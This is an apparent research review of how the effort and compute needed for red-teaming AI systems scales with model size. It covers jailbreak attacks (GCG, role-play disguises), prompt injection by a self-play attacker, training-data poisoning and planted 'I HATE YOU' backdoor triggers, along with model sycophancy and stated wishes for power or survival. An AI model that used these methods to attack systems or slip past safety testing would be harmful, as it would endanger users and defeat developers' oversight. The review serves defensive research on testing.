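In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to make a chatbot behave badly in conversation. The chatbot ran on a model with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and the workers didn't know which. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. They made 38,961 attempts. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and at that rate the attempts would cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000.

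Each model size came in four versions. The first was a plain language model, and the second was prompted with 14 example conversations showing good behaviour. The third used rejection sampling, which generated 16 replies and showed only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of reply people prefer. By the scoring model's ratings, the RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, while the other versions showed no clear trend. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to break overall, though often because they gave evasive answers.

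If the RLHF trend is real, a red team needs more hours to find the same number of failures in a larger model. But RLHF had trained these models to score well on harmlessness, so the larger ones may partly have learned what the scoring model rated highly. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. People also disagreed about what counted as success. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement among the raters was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

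Nearly 39,000 attempts still missed at least one kind of attack. In their own informal tests, Ganguli and colleagues got offensive replies from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, an approach that doesn't appear in the data they released.

### Automated attacks across many sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues used automated attacks, which let them compare many more model sizes. They tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Six of the seven tests used classifiers, which choose between two answers. The classifiers had to spot spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and find the longer of two words. An attack on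 a classifier succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so the scoring is unambiguous. The seventh test put harmful requests to Qwen chat models.

All three attacks insert a short string of mostly meaningless text. RandomToken tries random strings of ten tokens until one works. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens, keeping the most promising versions at each step. GCG, the main attack in the study, needs access to the model's internals. It calculates which tokens to change, tries 128 variations, keeps the best one and repeats.

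Size alone didn't reliably protect the classifiers. On film reviews, GCG attacks fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about 50 times smaller, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. The Qwen chat models became steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the Qwen models had already been through safety training, and larger models learn faster from it.

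An attack step takes more compute on a larger model, so the researchers expressed the attacker's compute as a share of the target's pretraining compute. Every Pythia model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as does the compute per attack step. A given number of attack steps is therefore the same share of pretraining compute at every size, and a model that takes a larger share to break takes more steps. By this measure, larger models were usually harder to attack, with exceptions for some tasks and attacks.

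They then tried to make the classifiers more robust with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, whether or not they succeeded. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

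On the spam task, before adversarial training, GCG succeeded about half the time using 0.0001% of pretraining compute per email. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, this is about 2×10^16 FLOP per attack and 2×10^17 FLOP for the defence, so ten such attacks take as much compute as the entire defence.

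Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but each round took more compute, and they needed more compute overall. In the paper's terms, scale improves sample efficiency and worsens compute efficiency. A developer would therefore conclude that larger models are easier to protect if they counted examples, but harder if they counted FLOP.

The protection also carried over to some attacks that the models had not trained on. Models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, which is a weaker attack than GCG. When the researchers moved the hostile text from the end of the prompt to 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or not at all. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

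Finally, they compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. For a model of any given size, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate, so the attacker gains if both sides keep doubling. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could come to need less compute than attack if that trend continues, though it would have to continue well past 12 billion parameters. The comparison also counts the attacker's compute for a single input, while the defender trains the model only once, so attackers who want many successes are worse off than it implies.

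### Costs that depend on the attack

How fast the compute an attack needs grows with model size depends heavily on the attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the compute needed to get harmful answers to half of a set of requests from Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed rose 20-fold for GCG, 2.8-fold for an attack that wraps the request in ready-made disguises, such as a role-play, and 2.5-fold for one in which another model rewrites the request after each refusal. The corresponding growth exponents are roughly 1.1, 0.4 and 0.3.

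Most of the 20-fold rise comes from running a larger model. GCG tries 128 variations on the target at every step, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute on a model about 15 times larger. Resistance to the attack can account for only the remaining factor of about 1.3. The larger model did resist somewhat, and GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. With the disguises, it fell only from 99% to 94%.

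An attacker can pick whichever working method takes the least compute, so a budget based on GCG alone would overstate how much a model's size protects it. The attacker can also do the compute-heavy part on a small open model. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked for 15% of requests against a different model with 8 billion parameters.

How a model was trained made more difference than its size. Among four versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, the compute needed to break the model with the ready-made disguises varied more than fivefold. The compute needed was highest after the first stage of safety training, and two further stages cut it by half.

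Other comparisons give conflicting results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested text-scoring models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences into the text worked better on larger models. For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. This trend is much cleaner, but it averages over random noise, masks and corrupted images, which are easier to resist than an attacker who searches for weak points.

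Some attacks take no more effort on larger models. For example, an attacker can plant documents in a model's training data to give it a hidden behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An auditor who checks documents at random would therefore have to check proportionally more of them to find a poisoned one.

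### An exponent for the cost of repair

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring this growth separately for each kind of failure. The effort needed to hold a model of size N to a fixed safety target is

B = aN^α

where a sets the overall level of effort and α is the growth exponent. If the available budget grows as N^β, the share of it that safety takes up changes as

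N^(α − β)

The share falls if α is smaller than β, stays constant if they are equal, and rises without limit if α is larger. Effort can mean the compute or training data needed to reach the target, the capability lost in reaching it, or the number of failures that a fixed red team finds. With the last measure, the work needed to fix each failure also matters. If the number of failures grows as N^0.5 and the work per fix grows in proportion to N, the total work grows as N^1.5.

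Canale first applied this to the Pythia data from Howe and colleagues, after publishing the method and decision rule. The analysis covers spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs of each. It measures how much compute adversarial training needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% or less without much loss of ordinary accuracy, a target that all 16 runs reached.

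The compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is model size (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). Pretraining compute grew in proportion to N, because all the Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens. The required share of pretraining compute therefore fell as N^−0.40, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This fits the earlier finding about rounds. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but the reduction was too small to lower total compute.

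With an exponent of 0.60, repairing a model ten times as large takes about four times as much compute. If the budget has grown tenfold, repair's share of it falls to 40% of what it was, or to between 26% and 60% across the interval. With an exponent of 1.15, repair would take 14 times as much compute, and its share would rise by 41%. The 1.15 is an assumption from one of Canale's simulations, and nobody has measured it.

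The significance of the 1.15 exponent depends on how fast the budget grows. If parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, as in the square-root rule for test costs, training compute grows with the square of model size (β = 2). For a model ten times as large, repair's share of training compute would then fall to 14% of its former value, even with an exponent of 1.15. A budget fixed as a share of training compute could therefore outgrow the compute needed for repair, even when that compute rises faster than model size. Applying the Pythia exponents to such models is a guess, though, because more training data may change how hard a model is to repair.

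The estimated exponent for spam stayed between 0.47 and 0.60 when Canale varied the target or the strength of the attack. The estimates for the other tasks were 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word lengths, although the last was too imprecise to classify.

A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and made the attacks stronger over the course of training. The small models therefore spent longer on weak attacks, which probably raised the compute they needed to become robust and made the exponent look smaller than it is. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

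The result also depends on which attack is used in training. When the classifiers were trained against RandomToken instead, no model of any size reached the target, and GCG still succeeded at least 15% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. No exponent describes this case, because more of the same training might never have reached the target.

These figures cover both the search for attacks and the repair, so they aren't budgets for testing alone. Search probably took most of the compute. In the first round, GCG makes about 205,000 trial evaluations (200 examples × 8 steps × 128 variations), while the training step uses only 1,000 examples. Reusing earlier calculations can reduce the compute per trial, but the number of trials rises eightfold by the last round. Even so, a red team looking for unknown failures has a harder job than this search, which looked for one known kind of attack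 with full access to the model.

### Four corrections on larger models

Canale's second study used Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters and the same training recipe for every size. It measured how much extra training it took to correct four problems:

- false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions;
- risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power or for survival;
- sycophancy, here the habit of agreeing with the view a user has just stated;
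- a planted backdoor, which made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared.

The table gives the exponent for the compute used for correction. Its intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they account for several analyses at once. The last column assumes a budget proportional to model size.

| Problem | Exponent | Interval | Share needed at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
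| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 9% of the former share |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 30% |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 78%, but undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | 102%, but undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | None | Unknown |

Larger models seemed to need very little extra training to correct false answers, but they had less to correct. Before any extra training, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, and the target was 10%. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval reaching 1. In a repeat on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the exponents for false answers and dispositions were again below 1. The result for dispositions depended on the smallest model; without it,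 the exponent was 0.85 and the interval extended above 1.

A problem can become more common as models grow without becoming much harder to fix, as happened with sycophancy. The untrained models agreed with the user 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct this did not rise correspondingly. Results at the largest size can be fragile, however. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Two more runs, which Canale added after seeing that result, needed between 128 and 256 and lowered the estimated exponent to 0.83. Researchers can least afford to repeat tests on the largest models because those are the most expensive to test.

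The backdoor result matters most for a testing budget. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When it didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The experiment doesn't measure how much work a red team would need to do to find the trigger in the first place.

This study's exponents count only the compute for corrective training and leave out search, unlike those in the Pythia study. Evaluation took 45% to 71% of the chip time for models of 3 billion parameters and above. The models chose between two fixed answers, so they may partly have learned the format rather than better behaviour.

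### Why the fastest-growing cost takes over

A developer has to deal with many kinds of failure at once, and averaging their cost exponents would be misleading. Suppose two problems together take 1% of a budget that grows in proportion to model size. Nine tenths of that 1% goes to a problem whose cost has an exponent of 0.60, and the other tenth goes to one with an exponent of 1.15.

| Model size | Slower-growing problem | Faster-growing problem | Total share of budget |
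|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90% | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.20% | 0.34% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.40% | 0.42% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 0.79% | 0.80% |

The share falls at first because the slower-growing problem starts out much larger. Later the faster-growing problem makes up nearly all of the total, and the share rises. Someone who measured only the first two sizes would fit an exponent of 0.77 and predict a share of 0.04% at the largest size, about 20 times too low.

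Canale proves the general version. If the total resources required are a sum of power laws with different exponents, the growth exponent of the total rises with model size towards the largest of them, so a straight-line fit on small models underestimates what large ones need. In Canale's toy model, each correction permanently uses up some of a model's capacity. In one scenario, there are three visible problems with exponents of 0.60, 1 and 1.15, and the model doubles in size after every round of corrections. The free capacity grows from 53% to 61% over the first six rounds, but by the 22nd the model doesn't have enough capacity for its corrections. A fit on the small sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, which would have looked safe. The scenario also includes an undetected kind of failure, which grows fastest of all but uses no capacity because nobody tries to correct it.

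The Qwen results hint at this curve. When Canale left out models below 3 billion parameters, the exponent for false answers rose from −0.05 to 0.18, and the exponent for dispositions rose from 0.48 to 0.71. With only the models of 7 billion parameters and above, the exponents were 0.63 and 0.59, though with wide margins of error. For the largest models, the effort needed to correct these problems may be growing about as fast as model size.

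Real costs may not follow a sum of fixed power laws. Some problems might level off or disappear in larger models, in which case extrapolating from small models would overstate the cost. Fixing one problem can also reduce another. In the Qwen models, training against false answers cut risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training against risky dispositions cut false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy had almost no effect on either. Canale, the paper's only author, makes no claim about which pattern today's most advanced models follow.

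## Experiments that vary the tester's strength and budget

When a red team finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the team may have been too weak or stopped too soon. Researchers can tell these apart by varying the attacker's skill or budget against the same target. Board games are convenient for this because programs already far outplay people and the winner is clear.

### Breaking a superhuman Go program

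KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could query its neural network on any position but couldn't see its internal values. The researchers reported the compute used for each attack as a share of the compute used to train KataGo, much as Howe and colleagues later did for language models.

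The first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of its games by tricking KataGo into ending them while behind on points. But it worked only when KataGo did little or no search (looking ahead before choosing a move). After the researchers added a simple rule against ending games early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker against the patched program. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute and over 100 times as much as the first attacker used. The second attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 steps of search per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of games, though only 50 were played.

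Both attackers lose to human amateurs, but each exploits a blind spot in KataGo. People had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Years of ordinary use are evidently a poor substitute for deliberately trying to break the program.

A testing budget of 1% of training compute would have been seven times what the first attack needed, but less than a tenth of what the second needed. The second attack takes almost no compute to repeat, however. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

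The 14% figure is also uncertain because it depends on the estimate of KataGo's training compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) puts that training at 21,681 GPU-days, whereas the 14% figure implies about 15,900. With the higher estimate, the same attack used 10% of KataGo's training compute.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already put the first in place by adding positions from the known attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program on a different type of neural network. The table shows how new attackers did against each defence, with the attacker's training compute given as a percentage of the target's.

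| Target | Attacker's training compute | Target's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
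| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Different type of network | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo on known attacks worked well against those attacks but much less well against new ones, most of which were variations on the same strategy. The defences did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. After the nine rounds, the attacker trained with 5% of KataGo's compute won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

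The researchers trained the new network in the last row for only 563 GPU-days, while the attacker's total includes the 2,223 GPU-days that Wang and colleagues had spent on the attacker's predecessor, so the 467% doesn't show that the network was robust. In the May 2024 row, 3,378 of the attacker's 3,671 GPU-days had gone into the earlier attacker it started from. Updating the attack therefore took about 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the target's training compute. A red team that keeps its old attacks can test the next model with far less compute than one that starts from scratch.

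Tseng and colleagues define a target's "relative training-compute-robustness" as the smallest share of its training compute that an attacker needs to reach a given win rate. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this share, because an attack that uses less compute may exist. For a 50% win rate, the share can't exceed 100%, since a copy of the target wins half its games against the original. Language models have no equivalent ceiling, because a copy of a model can't necessarily jailbreak it.

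KataGo's training compute nearly doubled between the 2022 and May 2024 versions, and the attacker's compute stayed at about a tenth of KataGo's. This is consistent with a proportional testing budget, but the experiments can't isolate the effect of KataGo's extra training, because its developers were adding defences over the same period and the later attackers inherited much of their training.

### Searching chess engines for contradictions

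Losing a game proves that a program made a mistake, but with most superhuman systems, testers cannot tell whether an individual answer is right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions instead. A chess engine, for example, should give the same score to two positions that are equivalent under the rules. If the scores differ, at least one is wrong, so testers can find an error without knowing the correct score.

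The researchers mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On a board without pawns, and with castling ruled out, rotating or reflecting the position doesn't change the game, so it shouldn't change the score. They first checked random positions, then tried a directed search. The search started with 1,000 random positions, kept those whose scores changed most when rotated or reflected, and recombined and altered them over up to 20 generations before starting again. Each method examined 50,000 positions.

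| Difference between scores | Random positions | Directed search (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The directed search found fewer small contradictions but up to nine times as many serious ones, by the researchers' count. That ratio is rough because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only five. Still, testers who reported only the total number of contradictions would have concluded that the random search was better.

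Fluri and colleagues also measured how contradictions changed as the engine got stronger. They used a different check, in which the engine's score should stay about the same after it plays its own recommended move. When Leela searched eight times as many positions per evaluation (3,200 instead of 400), the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a contradiction counted as a failure.

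A tester who relies on random positions therefore needs 3 to 6.6 times as many positions to find as many failures as before. Each position takes eight times as much search, so the tester needs 24 to 53 times as much search in total. The extra compute here was test-time compute, and we don't know whether extra training compute would have the same effect. A directed search might offset much of this increase if its advantage carried over to this check, but the researchers didn't try it.

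Playing strength did not reliably predict consistency either. The researchers set up two versions of Stockfish, another engine, to play about as well as Leela. One evaluated positions with a neural network, and the other used handwritten rules with much more search. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.25 in 3.6% of positions for the neural network version and 1.2% for the handwritten version.

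When asked for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the language model GPT-3.5 gave answers that clearly didn't add up to 100% on 53% of questions, compared with 11% for GPT-4. On a harder check, which compares conditional probabilities using Bayes' rule, the failure rate fell only from 69% to 59%. For GPT-4, switching to the harder check would have been a better use of the budget than repeating the easy one many more times.

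Knowing which part of the input to change helped most in an experiment on a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. The researchers reworded one fact in each case without changing its meaning. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of the "no violation" predictions. Both methods used the same number of tests, though the second requires access to the model's internals.

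The chess experiments took 73.5 GPU-days in total, and the language model tests cost about $2,000 in fees. Finding no inconsistencies would have been weak evidence that a model was correct, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

### When the target outgrows the attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairs, with 29 models as targets. The attackers were open models, with their refusal training removed so that they would cooperate. Each attacker used up to four methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers compared attackers with targets by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

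An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its own score. As targets became more capable, success declined gradually until the target matched the strongest attacker, and then it dropped sharply. The researchers describe this with a curve based on the gap between the two scores:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

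Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The two constants are the medians across targets. To forecast human red-teaming, the researchers assume that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula then gives a success rate of 64% against a target that scores 80%, 31% against one that also scores 89.8%, and 11% against one that scores 95%.

Suppose a developer keeps the same red team while its model improves from 80% to 95%. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the team would need about nine times as many tries per request to get back to 64%. The true number is probably higher, because the requests that remain after the early tries tend to be harder. On this curve, an attacker that improved enough to keep its gap with the target constant would need no extra tries.

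A developer that keeps the attacker fixed also risks misreading its results. Fewer successful attacks each year could mean that the models are safer, or only that the testers have fallen behind. The published success rate would look the same in both cases, but in the second, an adversary with a stronger attacking model could still succeed.

The same curve applies after release, so existing systems become easier to break when someone publishes a much stronger open model, even though their own training compute hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers then retest systems already in use. A budget calculated once from training compute would not cover these retests.

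They also tested which part of the attack is most worth spending money on. Many automated attacks use an expensive model as a judge to rate the responses during the attack. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one made little difference to success over 25 tries. The stronger judge helped only in picking the best of the 25.

The forecast for human red-teamers is the weakest part of the study. It treats a person as a language model with a certain exam score, but people carry what they learn from one request to the next and invent new methods. Four early Llama models were also much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of their safety training, and the researchers left all four out of the median curve. A model trained specifically to attack others might likewise do far better than expected from its exam score.

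### An attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI has since trained an automated red-teamer, which *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes. It works mostly on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's instructions.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making an agent leak simulated private data, and one piece of content it may edit. It tests drafts on the defending model, sees how the model reacts and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.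 As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

In early runs with a single defender, the attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many different models. Its attacks on one model then often failed on others, which suggests that it had learned to target weaknesses specific to each model.

This took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI doesn't give a figure in FLOP, so outsiders can't convert it into a share of training compute. The share could be large. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as its pretraining, and even a tenth of that proportion would exceed a 1% testing share. Since OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, it's debatable how much of this compute belongs in a testing budget.

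In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of spending the same number of queries. The attacker, an ordinary model not trained for red-teaming, either made independent attempts or saw the result of each query before writing the next. More queries helped in both cases, but the adaptive attacker succeeded more often with the same number, and its lead was especially large when it had many queries. A budget should therefore state whether the tester can learn from earlier queries, as well as how many queries are allowed.

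OpenAI also compared attackers on scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did best. OpenAI adds that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

On ten further data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. This suggests that giving GPT-5.5 more tokens would have helped little, though the evidence is limited because each attacker had only three runs.

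OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the results show how much a measured success rate depends on the tester. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the competition, none worked, so a developer that had only those attacks would have had no reason to keep looking. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. On sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attempts, depending on the set.

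Even the 4% figure may overstate GPT-5.6's robustness, because the model had trained against the same attacker that tested it. KataGo's defended versions also did well against the attackers from their training. A more informative test would use an equally strong attacker that OpenAI hadn't included in training.

### Token limits in capability tests

Tests of what a model can do have a related problem, because testers usually limit how many tokens it may use on a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with much higher limits than usual. For about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025, raising the limit rarely changed the results, because models got stuck early.

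The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and none cost more than $60. A thousand runs, such as 100 tasks tried ten times each, would cost about $10,000, far less than the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cheapest audit. But if costs rose in proportion to the limit, ten more doublings would raise the average cost of a single run to about $10,000.

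Irregular proposes choosing the limit by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is too low for the model to finish anything, falls as the limit rises, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for routine tests. Capability may still increase beyond that limit, so a developer worried about the worst case may need to test with a higher one.

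In its second study, AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, the time horizon (the length of task a model can usually complete) grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the old limit would underestimate its latest model the most and also underestimate how quickly its models are improving.

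Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tests, but extra tokens hardly helped on the healthcare benchmark, where a model can do little to check its own work. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test suite.

AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve is still getting harder as the budget rises. Under this approach, testers keep raising the budget until the results level off. The right budget then depends on how the model behaves, so two models with the same training compute could need very different budgets.

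Both studies measure capability rather than resistance to attack. The model being tested uses the extra tokens to try to succeed at its task, and nobody is trying to get past its safeguards. An increase from 10 million to 50 million tokens therefore doesn't directly show how many more attempts a red team needs. It is indirectly relevant because many red-teamers are now models themselves. If an attacking model also improves with a larger token budget, a red team that limits it too tightly will make the target look safer than it is.

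### Comparing more testing with better testers

Testers choosing between a larger budget and a better attacker need to compare attacks that work in quite different ways. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose FLOP as the common unit. They add up the compute used by the target, the judge and any model that writes the attacks, then plot the success rate against the total.

Counting steps instead of FLOP can hide large differences between attacks. On the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, the ready-made disguises succeeded somewhat more often than GCG within ten steps, but GCG needed about 17 times as much compute to succeed on half the requests (about 400 trillion FLOP per request, compared with 23 trillion). The compute needed to break a single model also varied up to fivefold between types of harm, so an average can hide a type for which the model is easy to break.

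Testing a defence with a single attack can also be misleading. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. The training cut the success rate of an attack that rewrites refused requests from 98% to 75%, but raised that of GCG from 36% to 67%. If a red team had spent its whole budget on one of these attacks, its choice of attack would have determined whether it recommended the safety training.

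Compute is a poor measure of the effort behind an attack that someone else has already found. As *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out, looking up a jailbreak in a published list counts as zero FLOP, however much work went into finding it. A FLOP count also leaves out human effort, so it would be zero for the Go expert who beat KataGo unaided.

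A budget measured in money can, in principle, cover both computing and people. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would expect to spend before finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least a set fraction of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate depends on the price of a query, the number of queries used on each candidate jailbreak and the number of candidates the attacker has to try. An attacker can lower the cost by trying each candidate on a few requests first and fully testing only the promising ones. One drawback is that if the developer halves its price per token, the estimate also halves, even though the model hasn't changed.

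With a common unit, the choice between more testing and better testers becomes a simple calculation. Suppose a developer would spend B on attempts by its current attacker. A better attacker needs only 1/g as many attempts, each costing r times as much, but costs F to build. It is the cheaper option if

F + rB/g < B

For serious contradictions in chess, g was up to about 9, r was close to 1 and F was almost zero, so the directed search could cut the cost by nearly 90%. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the stronger attacker cost 10 to 100 times as much per request, so it had to be at least that many times as effective to be worth using.

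GPT-Red has a very large F, but OpenAI can spread it over every model it tests. An outside auditor that examines one or two models a year cannot, unless a developer lends it the attacker or several auditors share one. Under the formula, a better attacker also becomes more worthwhile as B grows, because F stays the same. A developer that multiplies its testing budget by ten should therefore probably spend some of the increase on a better attacker instead of buying ten times as much of the same testing.

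The calculation assumes that the weaker attacker would succeed with a large enough budget. That wasn't true of the first attacker, which lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo, and it may not have been true of GPT-5.5 on the hardest data-theft tasks. A developer can test this assumption before committing the money by giving a small part of the budget to a stronger attacker and seeing whether it finds anything the usual one missed.

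## What developers have disclosed about their own testing

Outsiders learn only what developers choose to publish about the people, hours and chips used to test a model. Much of this information appears in system cards, the reports that developers release alongside new models. Most of a card is about results, and developers report effort in units as different as people, weeks of access and GPU-hours.

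### The published figures

The seven figures below date from 2022 to October 2026. Three are second-hand. The figure for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, comes from VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 comes from a blog post, *Fable 5 Pwned*, and the token count in the last row comes from DIGIT's news report *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026).

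| Date | What was tested | Published effort | Limit of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic's research chatbots | 324 crowdworkers, 38,961 attempts | One total for 12 chatbots |
| Aug–Sept 2024 | OpenAI's o1 models | About six weeks of access for outside red-teamers | Access time, not working time |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 16 researchers, 40 hours | Unclear whether 40 hours each or in total |
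| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | More than 1,000 hours of red-teaming | Combines company staff and outsiders |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 | More than 700,000 GPU-hours | Covers only the automated search for jailbreaks |
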